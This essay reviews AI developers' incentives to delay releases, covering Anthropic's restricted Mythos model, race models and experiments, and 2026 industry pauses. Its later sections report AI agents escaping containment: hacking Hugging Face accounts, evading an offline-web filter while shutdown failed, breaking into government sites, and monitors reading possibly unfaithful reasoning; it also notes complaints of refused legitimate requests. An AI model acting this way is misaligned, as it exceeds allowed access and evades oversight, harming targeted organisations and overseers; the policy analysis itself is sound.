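Some of the disagreement comes from the word "safety". Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that customers trust Claude because it rarely invents facts and does what they ask. Those qualities help the customer directly, so the market is likely to reward them. Preventing a stranger from using Claude to design a weapon protects other people, and the purchases Kahn describes give little sign that customers pay extra for that.

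### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nolan (2026) reports in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that it was the first model the company publicly judged too risky for general release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. This is close to the staged release that Landolt and colleagues modelled.

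By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities, and Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations (Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*). The vulnerability count comes from Anthropic and does not show how many the partners had repaired.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards gave more restricted responses to some requests about risky subjects. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". The release came about a week after Anthropic confidentially filed its draft prospectus, and The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* described the timing as carefully chosen for commercial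 impact. Both explanations may be true, and an outsider cannot tell how much longer Anthropic would have waited if it had not been planning a share sale.

Limiting access to Mythos did not visibly hurt Anthropic's business. Revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to more than $11.5 billion in the second, although Anthropic withheld the model for most of the second quarter. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. Revenue might have grown faster if everyone could have bought Mythos in April, but the loss was probably small, for three reasons.

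In June, Anthropic expected rivals to have similar models in six to twelve months, which would have given Mythos a lead of eight to fourteen months from its announcement. A two-month delay would have used up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. Anthropic may have overestimated its lead, because OpenAI had introduced Astra by early September. If Astra was comparable to Mythos, the lead lasted about five months and the delay used up 40% of it.

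Computing capacity may also have been short. According to Franzen's account of Anthropic's prospectus, cloud providers had at times refused to supply as much as the company wanted. If that was still true in the spring of 2026, selling Mythos widely would have taken capacity from models that customers were already paying for. A shortage would have given Anthropic a commercial reason to restrict access, in addition to the safety reason it gave.

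The restriction was also good advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release tells customers that it is very capable. Glasswing introduced the model to large organisations that might later buy it. Nolan suggested at the time that the decision could benefit Anthropic in the long run. No published figure shows how many Glasswing members became larger customers, so it is unknown whether limited access made money on balance.

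The safeguards in the public release may have hurt Anthropic more than the delay did. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that customers complained about Fable's price, data-sharing terms and refusal of legitimate requests. In September Anthropic released an update that it said would intervene 85% less often in medical and biological questions, and about 60% less often per session in cybersecurity work for some users. These percentages don't show whether the safeguards became more accurate or simply more lenient. OpenAI warned in the same week that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, so Anthropic's main rival may have had the same problem for a while.

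### The promise to pause

Anthropic had once gone beyond case-by-case caution by committing, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, not to release models above certain capability levels until it had adequate protections. Amodei hoped that competitors would feel pressure to make similar promises, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, warned in Perrigo's article that such a process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

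On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter article, Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and safety goals that the company calls ambitious but nonbinding. An earlier revision, in October 2024, had replaced numerical thresholds with vaguer ones. SaferAI, which grades developers on risk management, responded by lowering Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and lowered it again to 1.7 a year later.

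Anthropic cites competition as its reason for not committing itself. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the company accepts outside evaluators on the inside but considers any wider slowdown useless unless the whole industry takes part. Amodei has since proposed legislation to require such a slowdown. The argument has some force, because if Anthropic stopped alone, its customers could move to OpenAI or Google, and the most advanced models would then come from companies over which it has no influence. Amodei had compared the 2022 decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do so. Anthropic cooperated that year without knowing what its rivals would do, but by 2026 it was no longer willing to promise to do the same.

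Critics reply that the argument is convenient for the company. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic weakened its policy in steps, each at a higher valuation. That alone proves little, because the valuation rose so steadily that almost any change would have fitted the pattern. Stronger evidence is that investors kept paying more after SaferAI cut the grades, which suggests that they did not value the stricter promises much. Mowshowitz objects that in its prospectus Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research, which is hard to reconcile with a readiness to stop.

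Anthropic withheld Mythos within seven weeks of dropping the promise, so a company can delay a release without a binding policy. But Mythos was a fairly easy case, since Anthropic thought it was months ahead and business was excellent. A commitment matters most when waiting would hurt the company most, because a company without one can most easily change its mind then.

Waiting is also a bigger financial risk for Anthropic than it was in 2022, when the company had little to lose except an opportunity. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, according to The Straits Times, or about eleven years of revenue at November's rate. Franzen explains that usage-based sales supplied 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, that much of the company's revenue has no long-term contract behind it, and that Anthropic must pay for some computing capacity even if it doesn't use it. A long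 delay could therefore send customers to competitors without reducing Anthropic's bills.

On the other hand, Anthropic now has far more to lose in a disaster, though others would bear part of the damage. According to the prospectus, even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### What it cost to refuse the Pentagon

The US government imposed the clearest penalty for restraint. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes what followed. In February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided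 with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Commentators disagreed about whether the company had brought this on itself. Stratechery's *Anthropic* calls the company's concerns legitimate but its position "intolerable", and argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Anthropic's refusal limited how a customer could use a product already on sale, so the dispute is weak evidence about how much a late release harms a developer. It does show that a powerful customer can punish a developer for being stricter than its rivals.

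Anthropic lost federal customers, and it warns in its prospectus that, whatever the courts decide, other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. But publicity from the dispute also drew new users to Claude. Run-rate revenue grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, so any lost sales were too small to stop the company growing. They could still be large in dollars, because a loss of just 5% of November's run rate would come to $4 billion a year and would be hard to detect in growth this fast.

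## What models and experiments say about races

Formal models of a race assume that a firm loses less by waiting if its rivals wait too. Each developer's gain depends on being ahead, so all of them are tempted to cut safety work to move faster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given level of skill and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other, plausibly because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety it must give up to win.

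These teams have no customers who could punish them for carelessness. A later model adds a market.

### Two firms and their customers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two firms that develop AI over many rounds and sell products along the way. The market is worth *b* in each round. A firm that follows safety procedures pays a cost *c*. A firm that cuts corners pays nothing and works *s* times as fast, and the firms share the market in proportion to their speed. Customers catch a corner-cutter with probability *p* (the detection probability) and don't use its products that round. Its rival then takes the whole market, unless customers have caught the rival too.

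The last column of the table uses *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5.

| The firm | Its rival | The firm's payoff for the round | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | *b*/2 − *c* | 1 |
| Safe | Cuts corners | (1 − *p*) × *b*/(*s* + 1) + *p* × *b* − *c* | 0.6 + 2.4*p* |
| Cuts corners | Safe | (1 − *p*) × *sb*/(*s* + 1) | 2.4(1 − *p*) |
| Cuts corners | Cuts corners | (1 − *p*²) × *b*/2 | 2(1 − *p*²) |

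Against a safe rival, the payoff is 1 for safety and 2.4(1 − *p*) for cutting corners, so safety is the better choice only if *p* is above about 0.58. Against a rival that cuts corners, the threshold falls to about 0.43, because the safe firm gains the rival's customers whenever they discover the fault.

Between those two values, each firm does best by doing the opposite of the other. Suppose *p* is 0.5. A firm that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 1.2, less than the rival's 1.8, but it would earn only 1 by becoming safe. The safe firm would earn only 1.5 by cutting corners. Neither has a reason to change, so the market can settle with one careful firm and one careless one.

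When *p* is above 0.58, safety is the better choice whatever the rival does. Yet until *p* reaches about 0.71, both firms would earn more if both cut corners. At 0.6, for example, each would earn 1.28 instead of 1. They can't sustain this, because either could earn 2.04 by switching to safety and taking the other's customers, so competition makes both firms safer than they would like to be.

The required detection probability, *p*, also depends on *c*, the cost of safety. If *c* falls by half, a firm facing a safe rival does better by being safe once *p* is above 0.38. Even if *c* were zero, *p* would have to be about 0.17, because the careful firm is still slower.

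Customers in this model are much harsher than most of those in the cases above. An exposed firm loses all its sales for the round, whereas Bing, ChatGPT and Grok kept most of their users through their scandals. If an exposed firm lost only half its sales, cutting corners against a safe rival would still pay 1.2 when exposure was certain. Safety pays 1, so no detection probability would be high enough to make it the better choice.

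### A prize at the finish

Han and colleagues also offer a prize *B* to whoever first completes *W* rounds of work. Two safe firms finish together and split it. A corner-cutter racing a safe firm takes all of it and needs only *W*/*s* rounds. In the example, the prize therefore adds an average of 0.5 × *B*/*W* per round to a safe firm's payoff and 1.5 × *B*/*W* to the corner-cutter's. Detection costs a firm that round's sales but not the prize. If there is no other penalty, safety pays against a safe rival only when

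*p* > 1 − (1 − *B*/*W*)/2.4.

In a race of 100 rounds, a prize of 50 raises the detection probability needed to deter corner-cutting from 0.58 to 0.79. The market is worth 400 over those rounds, but with a prize of only 100, the threat of losing customers is not enough even if detection is certain. Safety can still be more profitable against a rival that cuts corners, since that rival may also lose customers, but not once the prize exceeds 400.

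Han and colleagues considered a longer punishment, in which customers also abandon an exposed firm in every later round. This works as well as certain detection in long races with a small prize, but it changes nothing where the prize dominates.

A penalty that took away the prize would be far stronger. California's suspension of Cruise came close, because it kept Cruise from carrying passengers while Waymo expanded. OpenAI and xAI, by contrast, stayed in the race after their scandals.

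When the prize is large, the main remaining restraint in the model is the risk of a setback that wipes out a corner-cutter's own gains. At *s* = 1.5, two firms are better off both being safe than both cutting corners if the chance of a setback is above 33%. But when Han and colleagues let firms copy whichever strategy earned more, safety won out only above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the firms race even though both would gain from restraint.

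Han and colleagues warn that safety rules would hold back useful innovation when the risk is below 33%. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to bystanders. Counting that harm could make a rule worthwhile at a much lower risk.

### Who finds the fault?

The probability of detection depends on whether people look for faults and whether customers hear about them. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) describes simulations in which press coverage damages the reputation of unsafe developers. Coverage can make safety pay, but not if the reporting is unreliable, or if following the news or making products safe costs too much.

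Rival developers could also punish firms that cut corners on safety. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe firms that can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, but that slow themselves down in the process. If the punishment is strong enough to stop both firms and the prize is large, safe behaviour prevails wherever firms would otherwise race against their joint interest. When the risk is low, such punishment can also block useful work. Rewarding careful firms, for example by sharing knowledge or staff with them, avoids that problem.

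*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same race on different networks of competitors. Firms cut corners much less when a few of them had far more connections than the rest, which suggests that persuading a few influential developers could change the behaviour of many. This may matter more for the wider AI industry than for the few frontier companies, because those all compete with one another.

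### An experiment with paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an AI race. They recruited 471 people online. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Participants earned £2 for taking part, plus a bonus of up to £5.

Each person played the head of a technology company against one opponent. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The payoffs for each round were those in the example with *p* at zero, so customers could not detect unsafe choices. A safe choice moved the player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

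The winner also risked losing everything earned in the race. That risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group did choose unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

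The rules of the game may explain why a 90% risk deterred so few people. In a nine-round game, a player who makes one unsafe choice against an opponent who makes none wins the whole prize and runs only a 10% risk. That player gets about 99 points on average, whereas two players who always choose the safe option get 59 each.

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. A player might have an even chance of choosing unsafe when both had been safe in the previous round. If the opponent had been unsafe instead, that chance would rise to about 65%. In the researchers' preplanned analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

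Players who were behind also chose unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players whose pair had just made two safe choices, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to about 57%. One unsafe choice gains only half a step on a safe opponent, so the typical effect would be smaller. The result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe themselves, the estimates pointed the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to choose unsafe again.

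The experiment had no comparison group of people working alone, so it cannot show that competition makes people less careful. It also cannot test whether customers restrain a careless firm, because the game had no customers and nobody outside the pair could get hurt. Players had two minutes to decide and £2 at stake, so their choices are a poor guide to how a company with lawyers, a board and months to investigate a fault would act.

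In Amodei's account of 2022, Anthropic held Claude back until ChatGPT's release had started the race, which resembles copying an opponent. But many other things could explain when Anthropic released Claude.

### When careful firms win their rivals' customers

Tsoy models a supply chain in which companies build on a provider's language model. Travel agencies, for example, might use it to answer customers, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra training data to make such errors rarer.

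In Tsoy's model, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from the others, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers move between agencies.

By Tsoy's formulas, if five agencies offer services halfway between unrelated and identical, each has 2.3 times as strong an incentive to invest as it would if they maximized their joint profit. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, the agencies aim for about 50% more data than would be best for the industry. But competition also reduces each agency's profits, which weakens its incentive to invest, so adding competitors can lower total spending on safety.

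The provider's incentives are weaker because it loses nothing directly when an agency's chatbot fails, and it gains from safety only by charging more for access. Suppose it can negotiate a subscription fee worth half of the benefit, and doubling the benefit takes four times as much data. It then collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies keep adding their own.

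These assumptions don't fit every developer. OpenAI, for example, sells ChatGPT under its own name and faces complaints and lawsuits directly. But Tsoy finds similar results in a version where the provider is liable for accidents.

A more serious limit is that Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. The model covers lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. After such an error, an agency can apologise for the bad advice and improve its chatbot, and its competitors will still be there to take any customers it loses.

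### A disaster that ends everyone's profits

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. A disaster is possible only once either firm goes beyond what safety research can handle.

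A firm's own development at full speed raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's lowers it at a smaller rate β. If the risk beyond the safe level is a constant λ, two firms that start level at the edge of safety face three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), they can't sustain a safe pace, and both race.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, they may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
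- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, they can keep to the safe pace, and racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that the firms get by racing together. A firm whose rival will race anyway compares the risk with the higher limit, because slowing down would mean giving up its own growth without slowing the rival.

If, for example, α is 40% a year, β is 30%, and safety advances at half of full speed, the firms race when the yearly risk of disaster is below 5%. Between 5% and 20%, they may or may not race. At 4%, both race knowing the risk, since each counts only its own lost profits.

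Even firms that could keep to a safe pace may fail to if they start too late. When the leader is far beyond what safety research can handle, it prefers to keep racing because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range, where each firm holds back because it expects the other to race if it races first. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival responds. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 15%, firms facing a yearly risk of 6% can keep to a safe pace only if hidden progress comes to light within about eight months. At a yearly risk of 10%, they could tolerate a delay of more than three years.

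*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that cannot resume once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes beyond a definite limit. If they find out slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival would never stop, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's decision may wait for the rival to stop first.

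Armstrong and colleagues find that information raises the danger, which seems to conflict with these results, but the teams in their model make only one choice. They learn about each other's progress beforehand, which helps them judge how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, which gives each a reason to hold back.

### How much faster do rivals go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and following a common rule. In its model, three laboratories go through a period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The first to finish has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stakes of all three.

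| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

A common rule here means the single pace that maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff. Under it, the laboratories accept another month of delay if this lowers the total risk by at least 0.25%, the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3%. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which raises the requirement from 0.25% to 0.75%. Its fear of losing the prize adds the other 7.5 points.

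The first row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would behave as they do in it. The prize matters so much partly because of this choice. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the prize for speed closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with more than 90% in the main case. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the period. The figures therefore illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

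The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and everyone still faces the danger from their work, so restraint by one company is far less effective than a rule for all of them. In Gan's model, publishing every finding immediately would have the same effect as a common rule, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies would keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

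In Gan's main calculations, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of laboratories, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, the travel agencies spend more on safety when they compete than they would if they acted together.

### Which faults can customers punish?

Competition has these opposite effects because of what happens after a failure. In the example from Han and colleagues, a safe firm earns 3 for the round if customers catch its careless rival, and only 0.6 if they don't. The chance of earning more makes safety worthwhile, but only if the customers, the market and the safe firm all survive the failure. If a disaster ends the market, the safe firm gains nothing and customers can't punish anyone. Firms would still want to avoid losing their own profits, but as Fudenberg and Koh show, that may not be enough to stop them racing.

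Markets therefore have the best chance of handling faults that customers can see and the market can recover from, such as invented answers. The market can recover even when the harm to victims is permanent, as when a company survives lawsuits over a user's death.

This deterrent doesn't work for a fault that nobody detects, however much customers would dislike it. When *p* is zero, cutting corners yields a payoff of 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against a careless one.

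Customers in Han and colleagues' model always reject an unsafe product once they know about it. Grok kept growing during its image scandal, so real customers may not reject an unsafe product when the victims are other people. In that case, any penalty has to come from courts or regulators.

Developers might also learn about larger dangers from small public failures with the same cause, but these models leave out that possibility. A chatbot that flatters its users has learned to seek approval at the expense of accuracy, and a more capable system with the same tendency could hide its mistakes from the people checking its work. Customers reward a company for removing the symptom they can see. If the company removes it without correcting the cause, the larger danger remains and developers lose a visible sign of it.

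## The 2026 pauses and proposals to change the incentives

OpenAI paused training of its strongest models twice in 2026, both times after one of its models had reached computers the company meant to keep off-limits. That autumn, the heads of four competing developers backed a slowdown that would apply to all of them. If the race models are right, such a slowdown should achieve far more than a pause by one company.

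### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, an OpenAI agent (a model that uses software tools to act on its own) attacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. The agent compromised accounts on four services, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its next major model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself.

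OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the rewards it earns. The pause applied to the models OpenAI was preparing for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

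OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers and extend its monitoring. It now expects staff to stop a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, so a job that used $100 million of computing would need another $20 million for monitoring. Part of the system reads the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect the model's real goals (Fortune, 2026).

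The new controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to work from an offline copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and contacted a public chatbot for help with a question. An alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

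OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to the company's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work resumed on 1 October (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026), 11 days after the escape. The wider pause may have been shorter, because OpenAI decided on it after stopping the first run.

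OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company has also let in outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Did users, investors or rivals respond?

Customers seem to have cared more about Astra than about the August pause. Two weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level and said that releasing it would require stronger safeguards. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Customers wanted the more capable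 model, so this demand isn't evidence that they rewarded OpenAI for its caution.

Investors' reaction is harder to observe because OpenAI has no listed shares. Even a clear fall in its value would have been as hard to interpret as Alphabet's after the Bard demonstration, because OpenAI disclosed alarming incidents at about the same time as each pause.

Rivals did not follow OpenAI in August. Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic has since admitted that its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

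The Senate began investigating the Hugging Face attack, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes lawmakers pressing AI companies to slow down. Pausing may therefore have earned OpenAI some goodwill in Washington, which would not show up in its sales.

A pause in training is a weak test of what happens when a company delays a release. Customers keep the products they already have, and any setback appears months later, if the next model arrives late. The two pauses lasted 25 days at most, or about 14% of a six-month lead, although the longer hold on OpenAI's largest run may have set it back further. OpenAI also stopped only after something had gone wrong, whereas a safety delay usually means holding back a product before anyone outside the company has seen a fault. Anthropic's decision to keep Claude private in 2022 is a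 closer test.

OpenAI says that pausing hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI was arguing for shared rules at the time and had a reason to emphasize what it had lost by acting alone.

### The calls for a common slowdown

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

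Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. In an interview with Oreskovic (2026) for *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, he said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside.

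A private pact could, however, violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have a reason to ask for legislation.

In November 2026, Amodei outlined such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

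OpenAI's proposal relies more on measurement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, who holds that post, suggested limits based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing evenly among ten words. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed threshold.

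A shared number would make it easier to tell whether a rival had broken the agreement. But perplexity is a poor measure of danger by itself, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, but has not said where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

### Why would a company ask for a rule that slows it?

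In the break-even example, a firm facing a $5 billion loss ships early because waiting would save it $1 billion but cost it $2 billion. If every rival had to wait as well, the firm would keep its place in the market and lose only some revenue from the delay, perhaps $0.4 billion, so waiting would leave it $0.6 billion better off. The firm can therefore refuse to wait alone and still sincerely want a law that makes everyone wait.

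An established company may also want regulation because it keeps competitors out. If complying costs $50 million a year, that is about 0.06% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $81 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. A shared delay could also benefit whoever is ahead by preserving the current ranking. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself.

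The companies' statements cannot show which motive matters more, since sincere and cynical executives would both praise safety. Support from rival chief executives doesn't show it either, because they all run large companies that could afford to comply with the rules. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its own promise to pause is also consistent with either motive.

A proposal's terms help show whether it would protect leading companies from competition. A rule designed to exclude start-ups would impose the same paperwork on every company and leave the leaders' most valuable work unrestricted. Amodei's plan targets frontier laboratories, and would let officials block training at Anthropic and limit the company's use of AI to speed up its own research. That makes regulatory capture less convincing as a full explanation, though lawmakers could later extend the rules to smaller companies.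 A rule can also be worth having even if its supporters profit from it.

### How each remedy changes the firm's sum

The same example can help compare remedies. Waiting cuts the chance of a failure by 20 percentage points, and bystanders stand to lose $40 billion.

| Remedy | Loss the firm avoids by waiting | Value of the lead it gives up | Net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $2 billion | −$1 billion |
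| The firm pays a quarter of bystanders' losses | $3 billion | $2 billion | +$1 billion |
| Every fault becomes public, instead of half | $2 billion | $2 billion | 0 |
| All rivals wait too | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | +$0.6 billion |

Liability makes a failure more expensive for the company. It lets the company decide how to reduce the danger, which is useful when regulators know less about the product than the company does. A recall tax would have a similar effect without requiring victims to sue.

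However, a firm held liable cannot pay more than it owns. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for companies whose assets would not cover the damage they might cause. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how little may be left for the families suing it. Liability can also delay useful products, because a developer that pays for all the harm it causes still collects only part of the benefit. For example, a model that helps find a cure would save many people who never pay the developer.

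**Compulsory insurance** deals with the first problem by charging the firm in advance. If a start-up worth $3 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $40 billion of damage, its owners' expected loss is only $30 million a year, because they can lose no more than the company. Safety work that halves the risk saves them $15 million a year. If the start-up had to insure the full amount, a fair premium would be $400 million a year, and the same work would save $200 million, provided the insurer could see that the risk had fallen.

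Trout lists other ways insurers can reduce harm, including inspections, deductibles, safety research and refusing to cover careless firms. But insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, because someone else pays for the accident. Some insurers have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and even hiding information. Insurance makes companies safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh these effects.

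For this reason, Trout favours a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophes at a few major developers, ideally through a specialised insurer that the developers jointly own. A company could not meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned, because it would still carry its own risk. Trout expects insurance to add less for ordinary product faults, where customers already give the firm a reason to be careful. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but could gain from a mandate.

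The strongest objection is that nobody knows the right premium for a disaster that has never happened. If the premium were close to $400 million, the start-up in the example would probably close. That could be the right result if its product is that dangerous, but a very bad one if the insurer has overestimated the risk.

**Outside auditors** can find faults before release and make them harder to hide afterwards. The third row of the table assumes that half of all faults now stay hidden. If auditors exposed every fault, the expected loss that the firm avoids by waiting would double.

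Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

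An auditor that depends on a company's fees may be reluctant to fail it. OpenAI's protocols for its outside assessors cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes over what the assessors may publish, but the company still controls access to its models. A regulator that assigned auditors and could stop a release would have more power over a firm's release decisions, but it would also have more chances to delay a safe product.

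**Incident reporting** makes a failure more likely to be discovered and lets competitors learn from it without repeating it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI has since called for common incident-reporting protocols.

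But a company that must report what it finds has a reason to look less carefully. Mandatory monitoring and leniency for honest reports would both reduce that temptation. Reports also need some confidentiality, because a detailed account of how an agent broke into a system could help someone repeat the attack.

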